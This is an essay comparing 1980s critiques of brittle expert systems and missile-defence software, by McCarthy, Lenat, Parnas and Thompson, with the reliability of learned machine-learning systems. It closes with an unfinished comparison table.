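# Brittle rules and learned generalization: how well 1980s arguments about software reliability apply to machine learning

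## What did it mean to call a program brittle in the 1980s?

A brittle program works on the cases its builders planned for but fails on cases just outside them, usually with no sign that it has passed its limits. The word became a standard complaint about artificial intelligence in the first half of the 1980s, when the United States government was planning to give computers a large role in missile defence and battlefield decisions. Engineers now build most AI systems by fitting their behaviour to examples instead of writing it out. "Brittle" covered more than one complaint, and how much of the old criticism applies to these newer systems depends on which complaint is meant.

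Two military programmes made brittleness an urgent concern. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so computers would have to detect launches, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets with very little human help. The same year, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Strategic Computing Program to develop a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Critics of these plans, including the software engineer David Parnas, argued that nobody could foresee every situation such software would face.

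The main kind of AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules its builders wrote down from human experts. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, the best-known expert system, describes two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts about a subject, and the inference engine is the general-purpose code that applies them to a case.

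A learned system gets its behaviour from training examples. In the simplest case, its builders collect inputs paired with the answers they want, such as ten thousand photographs of stained bacteria, each labelled with the name of the organism. The program contains many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes them little by little until the outputs match the names as closely as possible. Nobody writes a rule for what a streptococcus looks like. The builders hope that the same numbers will also give right answers for photographs outside the collection.

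That hope is most reasonable when the new photographs resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. It might come from another hospital's microscope, or from a technician who uses more dye. These differences are natural variation, meaning that they arise without anyone trying to fool the system. An expert system has no training set, but the cases its experts had in mind when they dictated the rules play a similar role.

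### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. They had some reason to think that physicians needed the help. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study of a community hospital in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13 percent of decisions to give antibiotics rational and 66 percent clearly irrational. The choice is difficult partly because a laboratory usually needs a day or two, sometimes longer, to identify an organism for certain. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to treat for several suspected organisms.

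MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 by 1978. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule: if an organism's gram stain (a dye test) is negative, its shape is a rod, and it is anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces the first steps of a consultation, in which the inference engine works backwards from a goal. The program starts with a single rule: if some organism requires therapy, and the program has also considered organisms that the cultures may have missed, then list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To test the first condition, the program retrieves the rules whose conclusions bear on it. Under one of these rules, an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease, so the program retrieves the rules for deciding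 whether the organism is significant. Under one of those, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule infers where a sample came from, so the program prints a question for the physician.

The program matches rules to facts literally. It stores each fact as an object, an attribute and a value (organism 1, gram stain, negative), along with a certainty factor between −1 and 1. It checks a rule's conditions against the stored facts one at a time. If a condition fails, the program drops the rule and tries another. If all the conditions hold, it takes the lowest certainty among them, multiplies it by the rule's strength, and stores the conclusion as a new fact.

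Suppose a physician is certain of the stain and the oxygen test but enters the rod shape with a certainty of 0.8. The rule about bacteroides then yields a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a second rule supports the same organism at 0.5, the two combine to 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74, so further support raises the certainty but never above 1. In a sample consultation that van Melle prints, a 55-year-old man has gram-negative rods in his blood. The program ends with four candidate organisms and recommends one drug, gentamicin, that covers all four.

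MYCIN worked well within its field. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared the program with clinicians at choosing drugs for acute meningitis before the cause was known. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, reports that experts from outside Stanford disagreed with MYCIN's recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own specialists.

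MYCIN also tolerated a fair amount of error and missing information. Its builders wrote overlapping rules so that one missing test or false reading would seldom change the outcome. They also found that the exact certainty factors hardly mattered, since four or five degrees of strength were enough. This is a kind of graceful degradation, in which performance falls gradually as inputs get worse or less familiar. But it covered only errors in the data and gaps in the rules, not flaws in the vocabulary and concepts the builders had used to frame the problem. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that if those were wrong for the case, there was "no hope at present" of a smooth correction. Calling expert systems brittle meant that they failed in such cases, not that they did badly at the job they were built for.

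### McCarthy's two complaints

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, wrote the definition of brittleness that others quoted. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) calls expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and because "they usually don't recognize their own limitations." The first problem mostly affects the builder, who has to extend the system, and the second affects whoever is using it when an unusual case comes up.

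The record of the most successful commercial system of the period suggests that "hard to extend" meant laborious to extend. R1, later called XCON, checked and completed customers' orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that it configured over 97 percent of the orders for one family of machines. People had expanded it from about 700 rules to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years. Roughly 35 percent of the added rules dealt with new types of computer, and another 15 percent widened the task to matters such as laying out cables. Bobrow and colleagues agree with McCarthy on the second complaint, saying that systems of this type, including MYCIN, often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops.

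McCarthy tested the point on MYCIN with two examples, and they come out very differently.

In the first example, a physician wants advice about Legionnaires' disease. Researchers came to understand the bacterium that causes it only after MYCIN was finished, so none of the program's rules or tables mention the bacterium. If the physician types in its name, MYCIN returns "unrecognized response".

Shortliffe's account of the program explains where that reply comes from. For most questions, MYCIN has a list of expected answers. It looks for the physician's answer on the list, then in a dictionary of synonyms, then among likely misspellings (in one sample consultation it changes "BLOD" to "BLOOD"). If all three searches fail, the program reports that it does not recognize the response, shows some sample answers and repeats the question. The check is crude, and it can reject an answer because the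 phrase is unlisted, even when the rules cover the condition the physician means. The builders kept such errors rare by leaving little room for free wording. For infections, they had the program ask whether there was evidence of meningitis, a yes-or-no question, because an open question might have drawn a reply like "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin".

In the second example, the physician reports cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines. This time MYCIN accepts the name and recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and McCarthy thinks the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

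The program's rules worked as its builders intended, matching an organism to a drug that works against it. But its variables could not represent what went wrong. They covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but by McCarthy's inventory they did not cover doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The program also did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. McCarthy (1984), in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, adds that the case involves two simultaneous processes, since the fluid loss continues while the antibiotic is working. He considered finding a convenient way to express everyday knowledge about simultaneous events a major unsolved problem for the whole field. An unknown name would at least fail to match a list, but the matching procedure had no way to detect that knowledge was missing, such as knowledge about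 dehydration.

One could fairly object to the cholera example that MYCIN's job was to choose antibiotics, that tetracycline is a reasonable one for cholera, and that any physician would know to replace the fluids. McCarthy concedes the last point and says that MYCIN does reasonably well provided the user has common sense and understands the program's limits. He reports that the specialists he consulted disagreed about whether it was ready for use. Some would have let doctors buy the program if somebody kept it up to date, while others thought it nowhere near usable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

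The objection is weaker than it looks. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that the builders wanted a program that could stand in for infectious-disease specialists where none was available. Physicians without a specialist at hand most need the advice, and they are also the least likely to notice what is missing from it when the disease is unusual. In the objection's favor, the cholera case came from a critic testing the program. MYCIN never went into service on a hospital ward, so nobody knows how often real users would have met such cases or recognized them.

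*Major Lessons from This Work* records another test, in which McCarthy told the program that a culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and that the patient was male. MYCIN accepted both answers. By then the builders had described a rule that let the program conclude that a male patient is not pregnant. But amniotic fluid was a permitted site, male was a permitted sex, and evidently no rule connected the site of a sample with pregnancy. Checking each answer separately against a list of permitted values will not catch a combination that describes an impossible patient.

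### Lenat's diagnosis and the Cyc project

McCarthy had called expert systems brittle. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quote his definition but apply it to all large software. They say such software has always had two main limitations: the labour it takes to build, and its brittleness when it meets problems its builders did not foresee. Expert systems were only the latest example. If that is right, any program whose behaviour consists of what its authors thought of in advance would be brittle, whether or not it used if-then rules.

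Their best argument uses a rule that looks too obvious to go wrong. A specialist building a medical system writes a rule that if the doctor asks the patient "do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, the system should conclude that the patient has X. The system runs well on many cases, but then it makes some mistaken diagnoses, which are traced to this rule because patients lie about some things. The builder adds an exception and has to list those things, such as insanity in the family or the use of illegal drugs. The list is bound to have gaps, and it goes out of date as new diseases appear and customs change.

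Lenat and colleagues call this a knowledge illusion. The rule makes sense to its author, who already understands doctors, patients, interviews and symptoms, but the program has only the symbols. The matching would work the same way if the rule read: if function F083 applied to A, B and C returns D, then conclude F002 of B and C. Those symbols give the program no basis for inferring that B might be embarrassed.

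On this view, people cope with surprises by turning to more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, and to analogies with distant fields when that fails too. A doctor at a loss, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy to contain. The proposed cure for brittleness was therefore to give programs the same general knowledge, including facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. Lenat's team doubted that machine learning or other attractive shortcuts could succeed without this knowledge.

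Cyc was the attempt to build the base by hand, and the interview rule shows how it was meant to work. The specialist would have to connect each term in the rule to concepts already in the system. Asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of communicating, and the exchange also involves remembering. Each of these general concepts has conditions for success. For example, the listener has to understand, the speaker has to want to communicate, and the memory has to be accurate. Negating these conditions produces a list of ways the interview can fail, even if no one has thought about medical interviews specifically. The patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or misremembered, or the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

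The derivation is ingenious but limited. It produces reasons to suspect a lie, but does not show whether this particular patient lied. Lenat and colleagues accept that such a list of reasons can never be complete, since one can always analyse an action one level deeper. A program could gain some warning that a conclusion rests on an assumption that might be false, which addresses McCarthy's second complaint more than his first.

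The Cyc team planned to start by encoding about 400 very different articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, along with the common sense that a reader needs to understand them. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the remaining 99 percent, about 30,000 articles, largely by copying and editing earlier entries, for a total of some 150 person-years. The plan depended on a guess that new articles would need less and less new common sense. In 1985 each one still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team expected the figure to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. At that point, the proposed cure for brittleness consisted of a timetable and some examples worked by hand. Work on Cyc continued for decades beyond that timetable, from the mid-1990s at a company called Cycorp, but Cyc never became the common foundation for other programs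 that its founders had predicted.

McCarthy agreed that common sense was what these programs lacked, but he doubted that rules like MYCIN's could represent it. A person who knows that colliding objects often make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid one, explain one, or explain why there was none. A MYCIN-type rule ties a fact to a single use, according to *Common Sense Knowledge*. Cyc's designers partly addressed this concern by storing concepts and their relations separately from any particular procedure, but they still had to enter everything by hand.

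### Wrong answers, and whether anyone can tell

The examples are easier to understand if we separate whether an output is right from whether anybody can tell at the time if it is wrong. A visible failure is one that the system or its user can notice when it happens, such as a refusal, a halt or a "no match" message. A silent error is a wrong output that looks the same as a right one when the system gives it. "Unrecognized response" is a visible failure, and the tetracycline example is a silent error.

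A physician who has treated cholera would spot the omission at once, but only because of what they already know about the disease. Nothing in the printed recommendation distinguishes it from a good one, so a reader without that knowledge would not notice the error. It seems best to count the error as silent and to treat the expert reader as a separate safeguard that may or may not be present.

MYCIN had two features that could have helped such a reader, but neither would have helped much here. One was its printed degrees of certainty, which weighed the evidence for one listed conclusion against another but did not measure whether the case belonged to the program's field. MYCIN gave each typed answer a certainty of 1 unless the physician entered some doubt, so it would have treated a plain report of cholera as certain. Nor could anyone read the numbers as frequencies. *Major Lessons from This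 Work* acknowledges that they mixed the likelihood of a conclusion with the importance of acting on it, so calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often a system is right) has no clear meaning for them.

The other feature was explanation. A physician could type WHY or HOW to see the rules behind a question or a conclusion, which was a real advantage of rules that people had written and other people could read. These explanations exposed bad rules very well, but a missing rule would not appear in them. After the cholera consultation, they could only have shown the knowledge that links an organism to a drug, and that knowledge was sound.

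Expert systems stopped and reported that they had stopped in only some of the cases that exceeded their knowledge, though later comparisons sometimes treat this as their usual way of failing. MYCIN stopped when a word was missing from its lists. When every word was on its lists but the situation was outside its knowledge, it still gave a recommendation in the usual format, as it did with the cholera patient and presumably would have done with the pregnant man. The interview rule fails in the same way, because it processes a false yes exactly like a true one.

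Even in the Legionnaires' example, MYCIN refuses only because the physician types the name of the new bacterium, which means that somebody has already identified it. MYCIN's main purpose was to give advice before that point. A day earlier, the same patient might have a fever and a few laboratory findings, but no identified organism. When asked for the organism's identity, the physician can answer "unknown", and the program then tries to infer it from its rules. It can choose only from a fixed list of 120 organisms, which does not include the right one. The evidence might be too weak to support any of them. If it does support a few, the physician receives a list of plausible organisms and a drug to cover them, with no message that anything is unrecognized.

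## Which 1980s arguments assumed that programs fail outside foreseen cases?

MYCIN only advised physicians, who could ignore it. Critics of the 1980s military programmes worried about software that would identify a missile attack, or fire at the missiles, before anybody could check the answer. Only some of their arguments assumed that programs fail in cases their designers did not foresee, and fewer assumed that people had written the rules by hand, although people now tend to remember the arguments as a single warning about brittle software.

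One way to separate these premises is to replace the hand-written rules in each argument with a function fitted to examples and check which premises are still true. If one is false, the argument's conclusion may still be true, but it would need different support.

### A diagnosis both sides shared

The Pentagon accepted that existing programs were brittle. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for a programme expected to cost about $600 million in its first five years, describes "computers with inflexible logic" as having limited value because military situations were becoming harder to predict. Its example is a radar from a recent conflict, which engineers had designed to follow every manoeuvre an aircraft might make and to ignore decoys. The other side, which owned the same radar, began sending aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon.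 The radar's aim jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four.

An opponent caused that surprise on purpose, unlike natural variation, but DARPA drew a general lesson from it. The repair was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not make it. Somebody had to diagnose the problem, re-create it at home, write and evaluate new code, and fly the code out to the radars. Even a crash effort took several days.

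DARPA promised adaptive machines instead, and it called expert systems perhaps the most stunning recent advance towards them. Unlike conventional programs, expert systems could explain their reasoning, and people could change their knowledge base quickly. That might well have shortened the repair, but it would not have saved the first four tracks, because somebody would still have had to notice the new tactic and write a rule for it. In this example, at least, "adaptive" meant easy for people to adapt. DARPA was proposing expert systems as the solution, and a year later McCarthy called that kind of program brittle.

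In *The "Strategic Computing Plan"* (1985), Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, three members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, restated DARPA's reasoning. They wrote that, according to DARPA, faster battles pushed commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers could not handle the uncertainty, so commanders had to rely on people. But people could not keep up without computers, so the military needed much more powerful ones.

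Their first objection is that needing a reliable decision doesn't show that anything can supply one. In a war that could destroy both sides in under an hour, there may be no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans." This objection doesn't depend on brittleness or on how the program is built, so it is just as strong if a fitted function replaces the rules.

### The moon over Greenland

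On October 5, 1960, a radar station at Thule, Greenland, sent a top-priority warning of a missile attack on the United States to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The Canadian air marshal in command began checking the warning, and after 15 to 20 minutes it turned out to be false. The station's radars had apparently picked up echoes from the moon.

This account comes from *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article Henry Thompson wrote with a British group called Computing and Social Responsibility. The article is undated, but it describes NATO's and the Warsaw Pact's medium-range missiles in Europe as new arrivals, which places it in the mid-1980s.

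A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, it can match the echo to one of those and calculate a far shorter distance. Something like this probably happened at Thule.

Thompson used the alarm to argue against launch on warning, a policy of firing one's own missiles as soon as computers detect the other side's. The argument assumes that a computer can make a reliable judgement only if its designers have described in advance every circumstance that might affect the judgement. It also assumes that nobody can do this when the range of situations is vast and the evidence consists of ambiguous sensor readings that depend on context. The argument implies that such a system will sometimes be wrong, even if its hardware never breaks and its software meets its specification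 exactly.

A program can follow its rule exactly and still fail in a case nobody foresaw. For example, an electricity billing program might subtract the units a customer has already paid for from the total used and bill for the rest. It would then send a bill for £0.00 to a customer who has used nothing since the last bill. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues more generally that proving a program correct shows only that it agrees with a model of the world, not that the model agrees with the world.

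People don't much mind a wrong electricity bill, because the company apologizes and corrects the program. Thompson therefore added a second condition, separate from brittleness. Automatic decisions are foolhardy when people also cannot correct the mistakes through the ordinary cycle of use, failure and modification. This condition explains why a weakness that people tolerate in a billing program would be intolerable in a missile system or a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

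The Thule alarm is good evidence that natural variation can produce cases a specification misses. The designers presumably knew that the moon rises, but they had not considered its effect on their radar. The alarm is weak evidence about expert systems, because it happened before anyone had built one and Thompson does not describe how the station's equipment produced it. A person also caught the error in time. But by the 1980s missiles in Europe were within eight minutes' flight of their targets, so a check that took 15 to 20 minutes would have come too late.

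If engineers had instead fitted the warning system to recordings, a few months of data from Thule would have contained plenty of lunar echoes, and the system could have learned to separate them from rockets without anybody thinking of the moon. So the premise that designers must characterize every circumstance in advance is false of a learned system. The weaker requirement is that the training examples include the circumstances that matter or resemble them closely enough. Lunar echoes easily meet this requirement because the moon returns every month, but an event that happens once in thirty years may not.

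Thompson thought reliable automatic launch on warning was impossible in principle, and wrote that it would not come "in five years, not ever." The argument comes close to supporting that conclusion for hand-written specifications. Whether it supports it for a fitted function depends on how well the function handles circumstances that are similar to its examples but not the same, which only experiments can show.

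Thompson also argued that simulation cannot replace live testing. The people who write a simulation work from the specification, so they leave out whatever it left out. Recordings of real events partly avoid this problem because they include things nobody had considered. But no recording from Thule contained a real missile attack on the United States. Examples of an attack would have had to come from test launches or from a simulation, and a simulation would have the same gaps as the specification.

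One difficulty with the argument is that it seems to apply to people as well. The air marshal had not characterized every possible circumstance either. Thompson wanted human supervision for such systems, so the argument must depend on people having some other way of coping with surprises.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Ornstein and colleagues argue that people deal with unforeseen events by drawing on a huge background of experience. When people give a friend directions to their house, they do not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will deal with those if they come up. Any part of the friend's background experience might turn out to matter, and people seldom notice that they are using theirs. Ornstein and colleagues conclude that these facts undermine any attempt to write common sense down. An expert system contains only what people have written down,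 so events that nobody anticipated are liable to trigger "anomalous reactions".

McCarthy and Lenat gave nearly the same diagnosis for MYCIN and similar programs. Lenat's team responded by starting to write the knowledge down, but Ornstein and colleagues thought that nobody could finish writing it down.

The evidence is a list of false alarms from the American missile warning system, only some of which show brittleness. A moonrise and a flock of geese each caused an alarm because the software could not deal with them. In another case, a failing chip put numbers into a message about how many missiles were on their way. In a fourth, an operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated an exercise as real. The last two were a hardware fault and a human mistake, which could have happened to a system that was not brittle. All four alarms support the claim that the main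 protection was people with judgement, who until then had always had enough time to step in.

If a function fitted to examples replaces the rules, nobody has to notice common-sense knowledge or put it into words. A program trained on a large amount of ordinary text is given thousands of sentences about flat tyres and what people do about them. Ornstein and colleagues' reason for expecting any set of written rules to fail therefore does not apply to such a program, though the program may still not have learned enough to cope with an event that nobody anticipated.

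David Parnas, who had resigned from a missile defence panel in 1985, later gave a good example of knowledge that people have but cannot state. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) recalls that early AI experts taught students to write character-recognition programs by asking human readers, for example, how they told an "8" from a "B". The rules that readers proposed consistently failed when programmed and tested. Parnas told the story as a warning against imitating people, but it is also an argument for fitting a program to labelled pictures of characters, because the readers then only have to name each character, which they can do.

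### Rules that grow by patching

Parnas had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft when he joined the panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization on computing for battle management. He resigned on June 28, 1985, and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He published the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). One of them is about AI, and its criticism is narrower than its reputation suggests.

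Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". AI-1 is the use of computers on problems that previously required human intelligence. AI-2 is a set of techniques in which programmers study human experts, usually by asking them for their rules of thumb, and encode the rules. He gave the example of a speech-recognition program that uses Bayesian mathematics to work out how probable each candidate word is given the sounds, which he counted as AI-1 but not AI-2. The best AI-1 work he had seen used ordinary scientific methods and did not try to copy how people say they solve a problem. He respected this work but did not expect it to solve missile defence.

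Parnas's attack on AI-2, his term for heuristic or rule-based programming, starts from the premise that rules obtained by studying people are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers then improve them by trial and error, adding a new rule whenever they find a case the old rules miss. This usually produces a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict, so "one never knows when the program will fail."

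This argument does assume that programs fail outside foreseen cases, since each patch begins with a case that nobody had covered. Parnas supported this assumption from experience, reporting that whenever he looked closely at a claim for such a program, its rules handled a few obvious cases but failed in general, and its author had left the rest as extensions for future researchers. He does not name the programs, so readers cannot check his account.

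Parnas does discuss R1, the program that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment. He complained that every discussion of expert systems cited this one success, and he had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare. That is compatible with the high success rate that Bobrow and colleagues reported, because a program can be right about 97 orders in 100 while nobody can say beforehand which three it will get wrong. Parnas's conclusion was mainly about when a program will fail, which cannot be known from its success rate alone.

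Fitting a function to examples doesn't require interviewing experts for rules, so it avoids the errors experts make when describing their own work. Training also adjusts all the program's numbers together instead of adding one exception at a time. But engineers who find a failure often still patch the program, by collecting more examples like it and training again. The examples can also omit certain cases, or be inconsistent because two people labelled the same picture differently.

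The step from there to unpredictable behaviour still holds for trained networks, and the argument may even be stronger. A reader could inspect MYCIN's 500 rules one by one, but nobody can learn much by reading the millions of numbers in a trained network. Engineers can measure how often the network fails. If it gets 30 of 1,000 randomly drawn new cases wrong, its error rate on cases from the same source is about 3 percent, give or take a percentage point. But they could have run the same test on an expert system, and for either program the test wouldn't show which case it will get wrong next.

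Another of Parnas's objections to expert systems does not apply to learned systems. Expert systems copy human experts, and for parts of missile defence there were no experts to copy. He asked whether anybody could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys. If nobody can, there are no rules to write down. A learned system needs example flights with known answers rather than an expert, and the people who ran a test flight would know which objects they had put on the missile. A separate problem is that the test objects might not resemble a real enemy's.

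### Small changes in the input

The essay on why software is unreliable covers all software, not only AI programs. Parnas began with the systems at the core of traditional engineering, which he called analog. Continuous functions describe these systems, so a small change in the input always produces a small change in the output. If a beam sags 10 millimetres under ten tonnes and 11 under eleven, an engineer can be confident about ten and a half tonnes without testing it. This holds as long as every part stays within its normal operating range, which engineers still have to ensure.

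Digital systems have no such guarantee, and engineers used to make up for this by testing every state, which worked while there were few. Computer hardware has far too many states for that, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Software has even more states and very little repetition. Parnas concluded that neither method works for software, and that this was a "fundamental difference that will not disappear with improved technology."

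Suppose a warning program treats any object climbing faster than 3 kilometres a second as a missile. It could classify objects correctly at 2.9 and 3.1 and still miss a missile at 2.99, because its output changes completely at a threshold that somebody chose. Real programs contain thousands of such thresholds, and they interact.

The argument depends on the premise that passing one test shows little about the cases next to it. It does not require an unforeseen case. The designers may have thought carefully about slow objects and fast ones, and the program can still fail on a case between two that they foresaw and tested. The premise is related to brittleness, but it applies equally to a payroll program whose users never do anything surprising.

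Parnas's premise that software computes discontinuous functions is, taken literally, false of most neural networks, because the functions they compute are continuous. But a continuous function can still change very steeply, and Parnas's engineer needs a stronger condition, that small changes in input produce correspondingly small changes in output. His argument therefore does not hold as stated for these networks, and whether a similar argument holds depends on how steep the fitted function is around the cases that matter.

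Parnas's remark about repetition gives little support for the reliability of a network. A network, like a memory chip, consists of many copies of one simple unit. Testing one copy in a chip is informative about the rest because they are identical, but each copy in a network has its own learned numbers. Whatever is true of the network, Parnas's argument applies unchanged to the large amount of conventional software around it, which reads the sensors, schedules the work and passes on the result.

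### No rehearsal and no repairs

The strongest argument against missile defence software did not assume that programs fail outside foreseen cases. Parnas described programming as a trial-and-error craft. People don't expect programs to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting them as writing them. Companies release software once they discover new errors slowly enough to satisfy managers. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires extensive tests on the ground and then in the air, in conditions close to battle. Errors still turn up in combat, where people correct them on the spot. Parnas mentions programmers the Navy flew to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

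Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test missile defence software, and a real attack would be over before anyone could find and fix an error. If software becomes reliable only through realistic tests and corrections in use, nobody could be confident that this software would work.

The conclusion is that even if the software would have degraded gracefully and coped well with every surprise, the people relying on it would have had no good reason to believe that before the attack. Parnas did not think a mathematical proof would give them such a reason, partly because nobody had a specification of the attack that was good enough to prove a program against.

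Replacing the rules with a fitted function does not affect any of these premises. It makes the problem worse for missile defence, because engineers who cannot stage a realistic attack to test a program also lack the natural source of training examples. They would have to use simulated attacks for both, and a program that had learned the quirks of the simulation would then pass its tests because the tests shared those quirks.

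But the argument applies only to jobs of this kind. If a program sorts photographs or reads X-rays, engineers can test it on real cases and correct its errors, whether they wrote rules or fitted a function. Thompson's second condition sets the same limit, and it depends on the job rather than on how the program was written.

### The defenders' reply

The panel that Parnas left, the Eastport Study Group, had members from universities, industry and government and reported in December 1985. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concludes that the software was within reach of technology that could exist within several years, but it concedes much to the critics. The group agreed that all useful software of any complexity contains errors and that there could be no full-scale test short of a war. It did not expect AI, expert systems or program proofs to be sufficient in themselves. It also judged the designs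 that contractors had shown it to be infeasible, because their software would be too complicated and nobody could test it adequately.

The panel recommended changing the design of the defence so that the software could be simpler. The contractors had assumed tight coordination, with every part of the system sharing information about every target. The panel proposed small groups of satellites that could each act largely on their own, within a loose chain of command. Coordination mainly prevents two weapons from shooting at the same missile. According to the panel's preliminary simulations, doing without it while the missiles were still climbing would require only about 20 percent more shots.

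In return, an error in one group would not spread to the others. Engineers could also test one group and infer how the whole system would perform, much as the United States already did with its missiles. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume that a similar proportion will hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another to malfunction.

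This is a serious reply to the worry about complexity and a partial one to the worry about missing tests, but it depends on the groups failing independently. If each of ten groups fails in one attack out of five, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten million attacks. If they all fail for the same reason, they fail together in one attack out of five. An unforeseen case is the kind of thing that would make them all fail for the same reason. For example, if the designers of all ten groups forgot to account for the moon's effect on radar, all ten would fail on the same night.

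Parnas had seen fault-tolerant software succeed only under certain conditions. Two of these were that people could predict the likely failures from past experience and that the failures were statistically independent. He thought missile defence met neither.

The Eastport Study Group proposed to achieve independence by having different companies write different software for different groups. It also recommended research on having several teams write the same program, running all the versions, and selecting an answer from their results. Because shared mistakes would count against this method, the group wanted studies of whether separate programmers tend to make them. It admitted that some coordination later in the missiles' flight was worth keeping and that this part could be tested only in simulation.

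Parnas and the panel draw opposite lessons from the space shuttle. Parnas cites a launch that software had stopped as evidence that extensive testing can miss a rare combination of events. For the panel, the shuttle showed that errors can delay launches and make headlines without affecting the critical code for ascent and descent. These points are compatible. A grounded shuttle and a missile defence that refused to start would both be visible failures, but only the shuttle crew could try again.

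The panel's report recommended attaching a margin of error to important numbers, which could help expose some silent errors. A report of 600 launches, give or take 4, could arise only if several independent sensors agreed, while a margin of 400 would show a commander that they did not. This method helps only when the sensors differ, so it would not have helped with a moon that all of them detected.

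Most of this reply also applies to learned systems, and so does its weak point. Engineers can train several networks and compare their answers, but networks trained on the same examples are likely to fail on the same cases.

### Parnas on machine learning

By 2017 machine learning had become the main method in AI, and Parnas thought his old objection covered it. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says that machine-learning algorithms "are heuristic and may fail in unusual situations." In 1985 the heuristic programs he attacked were built from human experts' rules of thumb. By 2017 he used "heuristic" for any program that relies on experience without support from theory and does not always get the right answer. A fitted function clearly meets that description. The statistical speech recognizer he had set apart in 1985 may well meet it too, at least if its probabilities come from recorded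 speech.

Because he had widened the definition, he needed new premises for the argument. The first was that people who write heuristic programs rarely work out the conditions under which those programs go wrong. The second was that a person will usually ignore a rule of thumb when following it would be stupid, whereas a computer follows its program regardless. He concluded that such programs can't be trusted wherever a wrong answer matters. The argument doesn't assume that the rules were written by hand.

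In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Parnas (2018) makes an exception for heuristics that don't affect whether the result is correct. For example, a navigation program might use a learned function to guess which routes to examine first. If the program keeps searching until it finds the best route, a bad guess only slows the search.

He also said that a program's builders should document where it applies, and that a trustworthy program should warn its users whenever they take it outside that area. McCarthy had found this missing in expert systems. He also worried that a program that almost always works can be more dangerous than a bad one, because people come to depend on it and may not notice when it fails. This concern about silent errors hardly appears in the 1985 essays, and it grows as programs improve.

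The evidence in the 2017 article is weaker than its argument. Most of it is stories from the 1960s, such as one about a doctoral student's program that answered questions about drawings but failed when Parnas tried his own examples. Parnas also said that websites could keep programs out with pictures of distorted letters because character recognition was still unsolved. By 2017, programs trained on examples could already read many of those pictures. This was a poor example for him to choose, because his own story about the "8" and the "B" explains why learning would do better than rules at that task.

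Others made the same point about learned systems without citing the old stories. In a 2018 column quoted in *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning* (2019), Ted Lewis and Peter Denning wrote that a neural network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but that critical systems will meet new and "often unanticipated" situations. Here the training set takes the place of the cases that designers foresaw. None of the 1980s arguments could settle whether a network really does badly outside those cases, or how far outside them it can go before it does, because those questions require measuring its performance.

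The table sets out what happens to each argument when a function fitted to examples replaces hand-written rules.

| Argument | Does it need failure in unforeseen cases? | What changes | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parnas: software is not continuous, so a passed test shows little about nearby cases | No. The failure can lie between two foreseen cases | Most networks are continuous, though they can be steep | The argument applies in full to the conventional software around the network |
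| Parnas: rules grow by patching, so nobody knows when the program will fail | Yes | Nobody collects rules from experts, and training adjusts all the numbers together | Nobody can read off where the next failure will be |
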